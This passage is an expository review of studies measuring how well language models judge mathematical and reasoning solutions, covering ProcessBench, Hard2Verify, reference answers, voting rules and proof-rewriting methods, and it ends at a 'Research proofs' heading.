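Every critic tested on ProcessBench reads the same solutions. Zhou and colleagues also varied the solver, having each of 15 models judge solutions by all 15, including its own. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models from 2024 and 2025, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They worked on 2,347 mathematics problems from eight public test sets (including GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench), 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language.

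The researchers measured how easy each problem was by the average success rate of all the models on it, over 64 attempts each. They picked eight of each solver's attempts, four with the right answer and four with a wrong one where they could. The critic received the problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning, and either accepted or flagged the solution as a whole, so guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. A reply with no readable verdict counted as half an acceptance, so formatting errors move a critic's score towards 50% rather than zero.

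### Rejecting right answers to hard problems

Critics accepted fewer correct solutions as the problems got harder, in every model family and all three subject areas. The detection rate had no clear relation to difficulty. To explain the drop, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a critic often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong.

One of their examples starts with Alice and Bob each holding a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents? Bob's bag holds six balls when he draws, and two of them have the colour that Alice moved. Either one restores the match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The models got this right in only 7.5% of attempts, but the small Qwen2.5-3B did give 1/3 in the solution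 that GPT-4o then judged. GPT-4o agreed that there were six possible draws and two favourable ones. It then decided that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had moved, announced that the correct answer was 1/5, and rejected the solution. (One particular ball out of six would give 1/6, so GPT-4o was wrong even on its own reading.)

To find out how common this is, the researchers drew 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty and looked at the ones GPT-4o had rejected. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's reasoning with access to the right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, and the share was lower on easier ones. This is decent support for the explanation, but the labels come from a language model, and the analysis covers only rejections, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o made such a mistake and still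 accepted the solution.

The same habit explains an odd result on the hardest reasoning questions, where critics scored below 50%. On a question with three options, a critic that always picks a wrong one and accepts only solutions that agree with it never accepts a right answer. When the solver is also wrong, the two pick the same option half the time, so the critic detects 50% of wrong solutions and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options they would agree less often, and the same critic would score 44%.

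The remaining 61% or so of wrongful rejections on hard problems contain no such mistake. The study's main limitation applies here, because it counts a solution as correct based only on the final answer. Critics were told to identify any mistakes, so a critic that rejected a solution with a right answer because of a false step lost credit for following its instructions.

Under Zhou and colleagues' scoring rule, a critic that judged every step correctly would score an acceptance rate of 96.5% on GSM8K, 81.2% on MATH and 67.8% on OlympiadBench, according to the ProcessBench labels for right-answer solutions. So acceptance would fall with difficulty even for a perfect critic. The solvers in the two studies differ, and the newer ones probably reach right answers through flawed reasoning less often, so these figures can't be used to correct Zhou and colleagues' results. But some unknown part of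 the first finding is an effect of the scoring.

### Why a strong solver's errors get through

When Zhou and colleagues paired every critic with every solver, most critics accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, but detection rates for wrong solutions fell steeply as the solvers improved. As a critic, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. In mathematics, a critic that only solved problems and compared answers would show almost the reverse pattern. Its detection rate would be near 100%, because it would accept a wrong answer only if it arrived at the same one itself, and its acceptance rate for correct solutions would equal its solving ability.

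Easier problems can't explain the drop, because the comparison used only problems on which every solver had given at least one wrong answer. At a detection rate of 17%, the critic misses five wrong solutions out of six. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its balanced accuracy would be under 59%.

Weak solvers' mistakes are easy for a critic to catch. These solvers contradict themselves, get basic sums wrong, or stop without giving an answer. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong solutions for such faults and found them less often in those from more capable solvers. When a strong solver goes wrong, it tends to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there. Faulty answer keys may add to the effect. If the key is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors of a solver that makes few real ones.

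The two Qwen models in that example are also related. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models across nine test sets, using 21 of them as critics. Better solvers were more accurate critics overall, but when they judged their own solutions or those of another model in the same family, they accepted more of the wrong answers than weaker solvers did. With solvers from other families, they accepted slightly fewer. Lu and colleagues class Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so their result doesn't apply directly to the 17%, and Zhou and colleagues saw detection fall for nearly every critic, related or not. Still, the example changes both the solver's strength and its relation to the critic, so it probably overstates the effect of strength alone.

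An earlier experiment shows the same preference for strong solvers more directly. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) presented critics with two solutions to the same problem and asked whether both were right, both were wrong, or only one was right, and if so, which one. They ran every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of pairs each critic classified correctly, for models that were current in 2024.

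| Critic | GSM8K, all pairs | MATH, all pairs | MATH, exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1 | 61.2 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.0 | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.2 | 62.4 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.6 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 51.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.9 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.3 | 50.4 | 22.6 |

Over all the MATH pairs, the 2-billion-parameter critic scored as well as the 7B one. On pairs with exactly one right answer, it scored 35 points lower, slightly below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four verdicts. Among larger critics, accuracy followed size only loosely. Qwen 2.5 14B beat Qwen 2.5 72B, and Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B. The four strongest critics recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were right, and did worst on pairs in which both were wrong.

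When only one answer in a pair was right, the critics' accuracy depended heavily on which model had given it. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the right answer came from the generally better solver, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker one. The critics were favoring the better model's answer, which works on average but fails in the cases where a critic is most needed. Stephan and colleagues found it more sensible to have the critic solve the problem itself and take a majority vote among the three answers.

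They also predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from stylistic features such as sequences of parts of speech, and concluded that critics judge largely independently of the reasoning. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Style also indicates which model wrote a solution, and better models are right more often, so even the verdicts of a critic that checked every line would correlate with style.

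A critic can state the relevant fact and still not use it. In one self-check from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), Sara earns nothing for her first four mowings. The critic copied out the clause about payment starting after the fourth, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a related failure called frame inheritance, in which the critic adopts the solver's reading of the problem and checks the work against that. On the puzzles and programming tasks in that study, between 85% and 100% of the reviews that endorsed wrong work showed this pattern. For one pair of weak models, reviewers also judged 30% to 75% of correct rejections to be lucky, because the critic had not done the work that would justify the verdict.

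### Is there a capability threshold?

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, balanced accuracy averaged over all the mathematics problems rose nearly linearly with solving ability and showed no threshold. When they sorted the problems by difficulty, however, the shape of this relationship differed between difficulty levels.

| Average success on the problems | How balanced accuracy changes with solving ability | Example |
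|---|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Rises at first, then stays flat near 65% | At 20–30%, Qwen2.5-72B solves about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%, and both score about 70% as critics |
| 40–50% (medium) | Rises in a straight line | Qwen3-32B solves about 80% and scores 75%; a model that solves about 50% scores 70% |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rises steadily, then jumps once solving ability passes about 90% | – |

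A capability threshold, as defined earlier, would appear as a flat stretch near 50% followed by a climb. On the hard problems, critics' accuracy instead climbs first and then flattens well above 50%, which is a ceiling on the better critics. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a threshold that no model had reached, because even their best solvers got only about 60% of these problems right and reliable checking might require more. They could be right, but testing this would take stronger solvers than the experiment had. The labels also contribute to the ceiling. If the share of right-answer solutions with flawed steps were the same as in OlympiadBench, a perfect step checker would get a balanced accuracy of 84%, so the labels alone would not hold critics down to 65%.

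The bend on easy problems is closer to a threshold, but it occurs at a very high level of solving ability, and below it, models that solve more problems are already better critics. The bend may also be partly a product of the scale, on which going from 90% to 99% looks like a small step even though it cuts a model's failures from one in ten to one in a hundred. On the easiest problems, the scale no longer separates models at all. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of them, yet their accuracy as critics differs by about 10 points. All these curves are based on 15 models, too few to locate a bend precisely.

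The larger objection to a single threshold is that a model's solving ability varies with the problems it is given. Qwen3-32B solves about 60% of one group of problems, 80% of another and nearly all of a third. Any limit depends on both the critic and the problem, so a statement like "critics need at least 14 billion parameters" can't be true in general.

The broad trends also appeared with Qwen3-235B as the critic and under two other instructions, one of which told the critic to solve the problem first. Two reasoning versions of Qwen3 also accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and detected fewer errors by stronger solvers, although the decline was milder than in the ordinary models. Unlike those models, they caught more errors as problems got easier, which suggests that long reasoning helps mainly when the critic can do the mathematics.

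A better critic therefore improves filtering most when problems are of medium difficulty and the solver is fairly weak. GPT-4o was little better as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems, on the easiest, and on solutions by strong solvers, where neither raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points. On problems with an average success rate of 70% to 80%, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

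Some results from 2026 suggest a weaker link between solving and judging. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models answered correctly between 16% and 99% of the time, yet their verdicts on other models' answers were right 88% to 96% of the time. Such a gap is plausible because spotting one counterexample can be far easier than finding a solution. But GPT-5.4 decided what was correct, so the figures measure agreement between models, and raw agreement can be high for a critic that favours the more common label. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on reasoning about sound recordings, found the more usual positive but loose relation between solving and judging. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered well but criticised poorly, while two small Gemma models did comparatively better as critics.

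Larger models don't seem to be better at spotting some flaws. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested critics on worked solutions with a required step deleted, asking whether the answer followed. A 2-billion-parameter-class Gemma model accepted 78.0% of these solutions, a 7B model 92.0% and a 26B model 95.3%. Accepting them is defensible when a reader can infer the missing step, and the larger models may have filled the gap themselves. In a proof, however, the omitted step may be the whole difficulty, so accepting the solution without it would be a mistake.

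### Problems the critic can and cannot solve

If performance depends on the match between critic and problem, a critic should do better on the problems it can solve. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) tested this in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, using step-level verdicts on 800 ProcessBench items, half from GSM8K and half from MATH. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each attempted the problems and, separately, looked three times for the first error in the benchmark's solutions.

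In every comparison, models gave the right verdict much more often on problems they had solved themselves. On MATH, GPT-5 gave the right verdict for 70.5% of the problems it had solved and 24.6% of those it had not. For GPT-4 the figures were 61.5% and 23.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 48.6% on the problems it had solved and 6.6% on the few it had not.

GPT-5 reportedly solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems and located 7.4% of the errors in the MATH solutions, but something probably went wrong in the scoring. In tests by Xu and colleagues the previous year, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5 on the same benchmark set, which would be impossible if it located only about 7% of errors. The cause may be a mismatch in how steps were numbered. In one published case, a solution for tan 315° falsely claims that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 quoted exactly this claim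 as the error but called it step 3, while it is step 2 in the labels, which count from 0. If the models often counted from 1, many correct answers would have been scored as misses. This can't account for every miss, since in another published case GPT-4 named a step three places too late.

Whatever the cause, with location accuracy this low, nearly all the credit came from accepting correct solutions. On GSM8K, 193 of the 400 solutions are correct. GPT-4 accepted 91.2% of those and located 4.7% of the errors in the rest, which gives

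(193 × 0.912 + 207 × 0.047) / 400 ≈ 46.4%,

its overall score. A critic like this does badly on any group of problems where most of the solutions are flawed. Hard problems are likely to form such a group, and they are also the ones GPT-4 fails to solve. Zhang, Fu and Jin acknowledge that shared difficulty may drive both results. Here it could produce most of the gap even if solving a problem did nothing to help a critic judge it.

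### Giving the critic a reference answer

A better test holds the problem fixed and supplies the solution that the critic lacks. If critics fail because their own solutions are wrong, a correct reference should help most on the problems they can't solve. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *No Free Labels*, using 160 finance questions that they wrote and an older set, MT-Bench, whose faulty reference answers they corrected. People labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. In one version of the task, the critic chose the better of two responses, one correct and one incorrect, then chose again with the order swapped. The table shows the critic's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, separately for questions that the critic itself had answered correctly and incorrectly.

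| Critic | Solved: no reference | Solved: own answer | Solved: human reference | Unsolved: no reference | Unsolved: own answer | Unsolved: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
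| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference, four of the five critics agreed with people much less on questions they couldn't answer themselves than on questions they could. A human reference raised agreement on both kinds for all four critics and narrowed the difference for all but Yi 1.5 34B. For GPT-4o, kappa on unsolved questions rose from 0.28 to 0.80, almost the level it reached on solved ones.

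Seeing their own answers helped the critics on questions they had solved and, if anything, hurt them on the rest. The solve-and-compare explanation predicts this, and it means that telling a critic to solve the problem first is risky unless the critic can solve it. The gain on solved questions is more surprising, because GPT-4o had already shown that it could answer these, yet its kappa was only 0.51 until its answer was in the prompt. Evidently, a critic that can solve a problem doesn't always do so while judging.

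With human references, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.56 over all the questions, against 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the small model's lead is uncertain, but it at least matched GPT-4o. The critics also did more than match words, since software that picked the response most similar to the reference got a kappa of at most 0.38, while the worst critic reached 0.50 with the same references.

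Part of every gain from human references comes from how the labels were made. The annotators graded against those same references and were told to treat them as right even if they noticed an error, so a critic that receives the reference will agree with the annotators somewhat more for that reason alone.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, a difference within the margin of error. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had deliberately falsified, because critics rejected correct responses. GPT-4o occasionally rejected a bad reference. When one swapped the definitions of two retirement products, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response.

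Critics differ in accuracy even when they can see the correct answer. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), models were given the correct answers and graded other answers to questions about company reports. On a strict measure of agreement with a human grader, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.7%. On a looser measure that treated "correct" and "incomplete" alike, both scored about 84%. The weaker model could tell roughly whether an answer was on track but had trouble distinguishing correct answers from incomplete ones.

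None of these experiments gave references to critics that judge individual steps, where the kind of reference is likely to matter. The correct final answer alone didn't help the labelling model of Rahman and colleagues, and a final answer can't show where the reasoning went wrong. On ProcessBench, only the human annotators had full reference solutions, so part of the gap between them and the critics may come from those solutions rather than from mathematical skill.

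## Hard2Verify: checking each step of Olympiad proofs by frontier models

ProcessBench contains only solutions by open models from 2024 or earlier, and critics catch a weak solver's errors more easily than a strong one's. In October 2025 Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify, which tests critics on harder problems and on solutions by the frontier models of that time. Its 80 problems all became public in July 2024 or later. They come from ten sources, including the Putnam competition and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and almost half are from the IMO's shortlists of candidate problems.

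GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one proof per problem and divided it into steps. They could reason at length but had no web search or code. The researchers discarded garbled answers and those with only a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, or about nine each. The problem is open-ended in 78.5% of the solutions, so a critic can't rely on remembering the final answer. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, found that the solutions averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 for the Olympiad-level solutions in ProcessBench.

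Fifty-two annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours labelling. They had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. Pandit and colleagues don't report a rate of agreement between graders, so it's hard to know how high a critic could reasonably score.

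A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or builds on one. Some errors are not in any written step. For example, if a proof never considers one of the possible cases, the graders mark the conclusion as wrong. If a solver writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the graders check that it does.

Under these rules, 1,080 steps (58%) are correct and 780 are wrong. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions have no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. With so few correct solutions, chance alone can easily move a critic's acceptance rate for whole solutions by ten points, while rates for single steps are much steadier.

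### Results for 29 critics

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted critics and 6 process reward models. In the main task, the critic labels every step as correct or incorrect. The first-error task uses a separate prompt. The table shows results for about half of the critics, in percent.

| Critic | Steps: acceptance | Steps: detection | Steps: balanced accuracy | First error: acceptance | First error: location | First error: balanced accuracy |
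|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 78.7 | 73.8 | 46.8 | 60.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1 | 57.3 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 70.6 | 81.0 | 26.0 | 53.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97.0 | 36.5 | 66.8 | 88.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
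| Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 37.6 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 22.8 | 45.9 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0 | 48.4 | 64.2 | 27.8 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 56.2 | 92.9 | 12.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 42.9 | 10.1 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 28.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 54.3 | 97.6 | 1.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4 | 13.2 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 9.5 | 29.8 |

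GPT-5 was the best critic on both tasks, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on steps but only 70.6% on the first error. When it labelled every step, it flagged at least one step in 93.7% of the flawed solutions, but when asked for the first error, it named the right step in only 62.7% of them. The step task penalizes a critic less for locating the first error incorrectly. If a nine-step proof is wrong from step 3 onward, a critic that first objects at step 4 can still catch six of the seven flawed steps, but it gets no credit on the first-error task.

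Most critics scored far lower here than on ProcessBench. These are balanced F1 scores for the first-error task on both benchmarks:

| Critic | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 34.3 |

Llama-3.3-70B fell the furthest, from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify. It accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions and located the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed ones. The setups differ somewhat, since Llama and Qwen2.5-72B had eight votes per solution on ProcessBench and a single reply here, but voting added less than 3 points to Qwen2.5-72B's score. The harder problems, the stronger solvers and the stricter demand for justification could all have contributed to the drop, but these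 scores don't show how much each did.

### How weak critics fail

On ProcessBench, some small critics accepted almost everything and others rejected almost everything, but on Hard2Verify nearly all the prompted critics fail by being lenient. Pandit and colleagues ranked them from strongest to weakest and found that error detection fell towards zero down the ranking while acceptance rose towards 100%.

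Hard2Verify gives an example from a problem on the 2023 IMO shortlist. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions are equal at one point, then treated them as identical and matched their coefficients. That doesn't follow, since x and x², for instance, are equal at x = 1. The human graders marked the step as wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open critic from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the jump from one point to all points.

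When a lenient model does flag a step as wrong, the flag can still be useful. The published rates imply that Llama-3.3-70B flagged only 96 of the 1,860 steps, and that 79 of those flags (82%) were correct. Its acceptance of a step is weak evidence that the step is correct, because it also accepted 701 of the 780 wrong steps. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 271 steps and was right about 103 of them (38%), which is below the 42% expected from flagging steps at random.

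Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking proofs may require a baseline level of solving ability, because the ranking of the critics roughly follows their mathematical ability. However, they didn't measure how well the 29 critics solve these problems. A few critics have a balanced accuracy on steps close to 50%, as expected if there were such a baseline. But scores rise gradually from 48.8% to 86.5%, with no gap wider than 6 points between neighbouring prompted critics.

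Long reasoning matters more than size in these results. The three dense Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all reasoned at length before answering and scored between 64.0% and 65.5%. Even the smallest beat GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B by about 9 to 11 points.

### What a guesser would score

Pandit and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, with a balanced F1 of 37.3 in the first-error task, as well below random guessing, which they set at 50%. That level is too high for this task, and the best possible guesser shows by how much. Say it answers "no error" with probability q and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random:

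- acceptance rate = q
- location accuracy = (1 − q) / 9
- balanced F1 = 2q(1 − q) / (1 + 8q)

The last expression has a maximum of 12.5%, at q = 1/4. That is the best a blind guesser can do on nine-step solutions. A guesser who knew that errors usually begin a few steps in could do somewhat better.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores three times as high as a guesser. Only three of the 29 critics score below 12.5: Llama-3.3-70B and two small process reward models from Skywork, which score 8.4 and 7.5.

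Balanced accuracy has the opposite problem, because a model that always answers "no error" scores exactly 50%. Llama's 49.4% therefore reflects almost no checking, while Qwen3-8B scored lower, at 45.9%, even though it correctly located the error in 36 flawed solutions.

### Is verifying easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own proofs. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the solver got right with the share of steps on which its verdict matched the human label. The second share was nearly always higher. They conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that critics may not need to be as powerful as the solvers they check.

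The comparison needs a baseline. Let s be the share of correct steps, A the critic's acceptance rate and D its detection rate. Then

agreement with the human labels = s × A + (1 − s) × D.

A critic that accepts every step has A = 1 and D = 0, so its agreement equals s, the solver's score. A critic does better if it flags more wrong steps than correct ones. Over the whole benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B agrees with 61.4% of the labels, while the solvers got 58.1% of the steps right. By this test, verifying is easier for Llama than solving was for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, even though Llama misses nine out of ten errors.

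A fairer test of the conclusion is whether a weaker critic catches a stronger solver's errors, and the results on this test count against it. All three models caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. Claude, the weakest critic of the three, missed most of the other two models' mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini both had their lowest detection rates on Gemini's proofs. Gemini also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's.

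### Longer reasoning and repeated verdicts

Critics judged steps more accurately when they reasoned more. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% in relative terms, to 85.8.

Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 short judgments per solution from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest setting, but taking majority votes over 4 to 16 of them hardly changed the score. They suggest that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than several rushed readings.

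Another possible explanation is the voting rule. Suppose a critic catches a certain error in 30% of its readings. A majority of three independent readings catches it only 22% of the time, because voting reinforces whichever verdict is more common. If one objection is enough to flag the step, three readings catch the error 66% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms, since a correct step that the critic wrongly flags in 5% of single readings is now flagged 14% of the time.

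Wang and colleagues tried both rules on Hard2Verify with three readings by gpt-oss-120B at its highest setting. They also had the three copies debate their objections under a moderator without access to the proof.

| How the verdicts were combined | Detection rate | Flags that were right | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 52–55% | 85–87% | 67–69 |
| Majority vote | 52.4% | 87.2% | 67.4 |
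| Any one objection | 74.1% | 80.8% | 80.2 |
| Discussion | 78.6% | 80.8% | 82.3 |

So repeated readings hold useful information about these proofs, and majority voting discards most of it. Majority votes worked better for Rahman and colleagues when they labelled training data, probably because their critic was already right about most steps. On Hard2Verify, a critic misses many of the errors on most readings. Discussion scored only 2 points higher than the simple rule here, and a point lower than it with three copies of a weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B.

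The gain was also inexpensive. Running three copies of gpt-oss-120B on all 200 solutions cost $12.35, including the discussion, while a single reading by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7. Adding four much weaker critics to GPT-5.4 raised its score only from 83.9 to 84.4.

### How the question is put

A critic can find the first error by naming the step directly or by labelling every step, in which case its answer is the first step it marks as wrong. Pandit and colleagues compared the two prompts for all 23 prompted critics. Labelling every step raised balanced F1 for 12 and lowered it for 11. The stronger critics tended to gain, which the researchers attributed to closer inspection of each step.

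The separate rates, which follow from the published scores, suggest something different.

| Critic | Acceptance: naming the step | Acceptance: labelling every step | Location: naming the step | Location: labelling every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 81.0% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4% | 90.5% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% | 97.6% | 30.4% | 20.3% |
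| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.9% | 90.5% | 10.1% | 5.7% |

All five critics became more lenient when they labelled every step, perhaps because a prompt that asks for the first incorrect step encourages a critic to find one. Of the five, only GPT-5 located clearly more errors. Gemini located no more errors, but its balanced F1 rose by 10 points because it accepted 34 of the 42 correct solutions instead of 22. Qwen2.5-72B also became more lenient, but it was already finding few errors, so its balanced F1 fell from 16.4 to 10.7. Among all 23 critics, 19 improved on balanced accuracy.

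Differences in prompts also complicate comparisons between generations of models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues prompted newer critics to list defects and leave out any objection they couldn't make specific. Balanced F1 on steps was 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models scored from about 50 to 69. Margins of error ranged from about 3 points for GPT-5.4 to 7 for some open models.

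The new prompt probably made critics hold back objections, since the score of gpt-oss-120B, which is the same model in both papers, fell from 74.6 in the 2025 results to between 65 and 69. Gemini's score is also lower than the 83.1 that Gemini 2.5 Pro got in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini got worse. The wording made little difference for GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the original prompt. GPT-5 had scored 85.8, so this benchmark shows no sign of progress between those two models. Disputable labels may be part of the reason, but it is impossible to tell without agreement rates for the graders.

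### Rewriting the proof before checking it

Another way to help a critic is to change what it reads. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a language model rewrite the proof as a set of modules, still in ordinary mathematical prose. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The method then works as follows:

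1. A separate call checks each module, taking the results it cites as given.
2. Another call reads all the objections, decides which are genuine, and matches them to steps of the original proof.
3. The whole process runs several times, and an objection in any run is enough to flag a step.

One example is a solution to the last problem of the 2024 IMO. The solver proved that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d, but later used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} contains no such pair but has members of both signs. The rewritten proof lists the earlier result among the premises of the later argument, so the critic can compare the two without keeping track of the whole proof.

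On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini as the critic and eight runs, the method found about 90% of the wrong steps. Direct prompting with eight runs found about as many, but the rewritten proofs led to 28% fewer false flags per solution, so a reader would waste less time on them.

Splitting the work into small calls did not by itself produce this gain. When Barkallah and colleagues had the critic judge each original step in its own call, with the full solution visible, it needed about 56 calls per solution to catch as many errors as direct prompting caught in one. When the critic saw only the problem and the single step, it caught fewer errors and raised more false flags. A critic that can't see the earlier steps can't tell whether a step rests on a mistake in them. Without its second stage, the method did worse than direct prompting, because many of the critic's objections to single modules weren't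 real errors.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, go further by using Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks proofs. Their system splits each written step into small moves, recording what the solver may assume and what remains to be proved before and after each one. It looks for the earliest suspicious move and turns that move, with a few before it, into explicit claims. If a move divides the proof into cases, for example, one claim is that the cases cover every possibility. The system translates these claims into Lean and tries to prove or refute them. It treats a failed attempt as inconclusive, since a true claim may be hard to prove.

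The translation is the weak point. Lean can confirm only the statement it receives, and a translation that drops an assumption or reverses an implication may be provable when the solver's claim is false. The system therefore scores each translation from 0 to 1:

faithfulness = √(match of premises × match of conclusion) × match of overall meaning

It discards translations that score too low. A translation that keeps every premise but captures only a quarter of the conclusion can score at most √0.25 = 0.5.

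The test proofs came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and experts marked the first error, if any, in each. They cover 350 Olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university-level problems. With GPT-5.4 as the checker, the full system correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of the Olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% for direct prompting. On the university proofs, it scored 84.5%, compared with 75.0% for direct prompting. These percentages pool correct and flawed proofs, and GPT-4o is a much weaker solver than the models in Hard2Verify, so they aren't comparable to the scores above.

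Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from. The table gives the share of exactly right answers on the Olympiad proofs.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small moves, judged in prose only | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full system without the faithfulness filter | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The 9-billion-parameter critic gained 17 points from judging small moves alone, and the formal checks added 3. GPT-5.4 gained only 1 point from judging small moves but 8 from the formal checks. Without the filter on translations, formal checking slightly lowered GPT-5.4's score.

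The critics' ranking also depended on the set of proofs. With direct prompting, DeepSeek-v4-Pro came second of six on the university set, at 72.0%, and last on the Olympiad set, at 48.0%, almost 6 points behind Qwen3.5-9B.

### Research proofs

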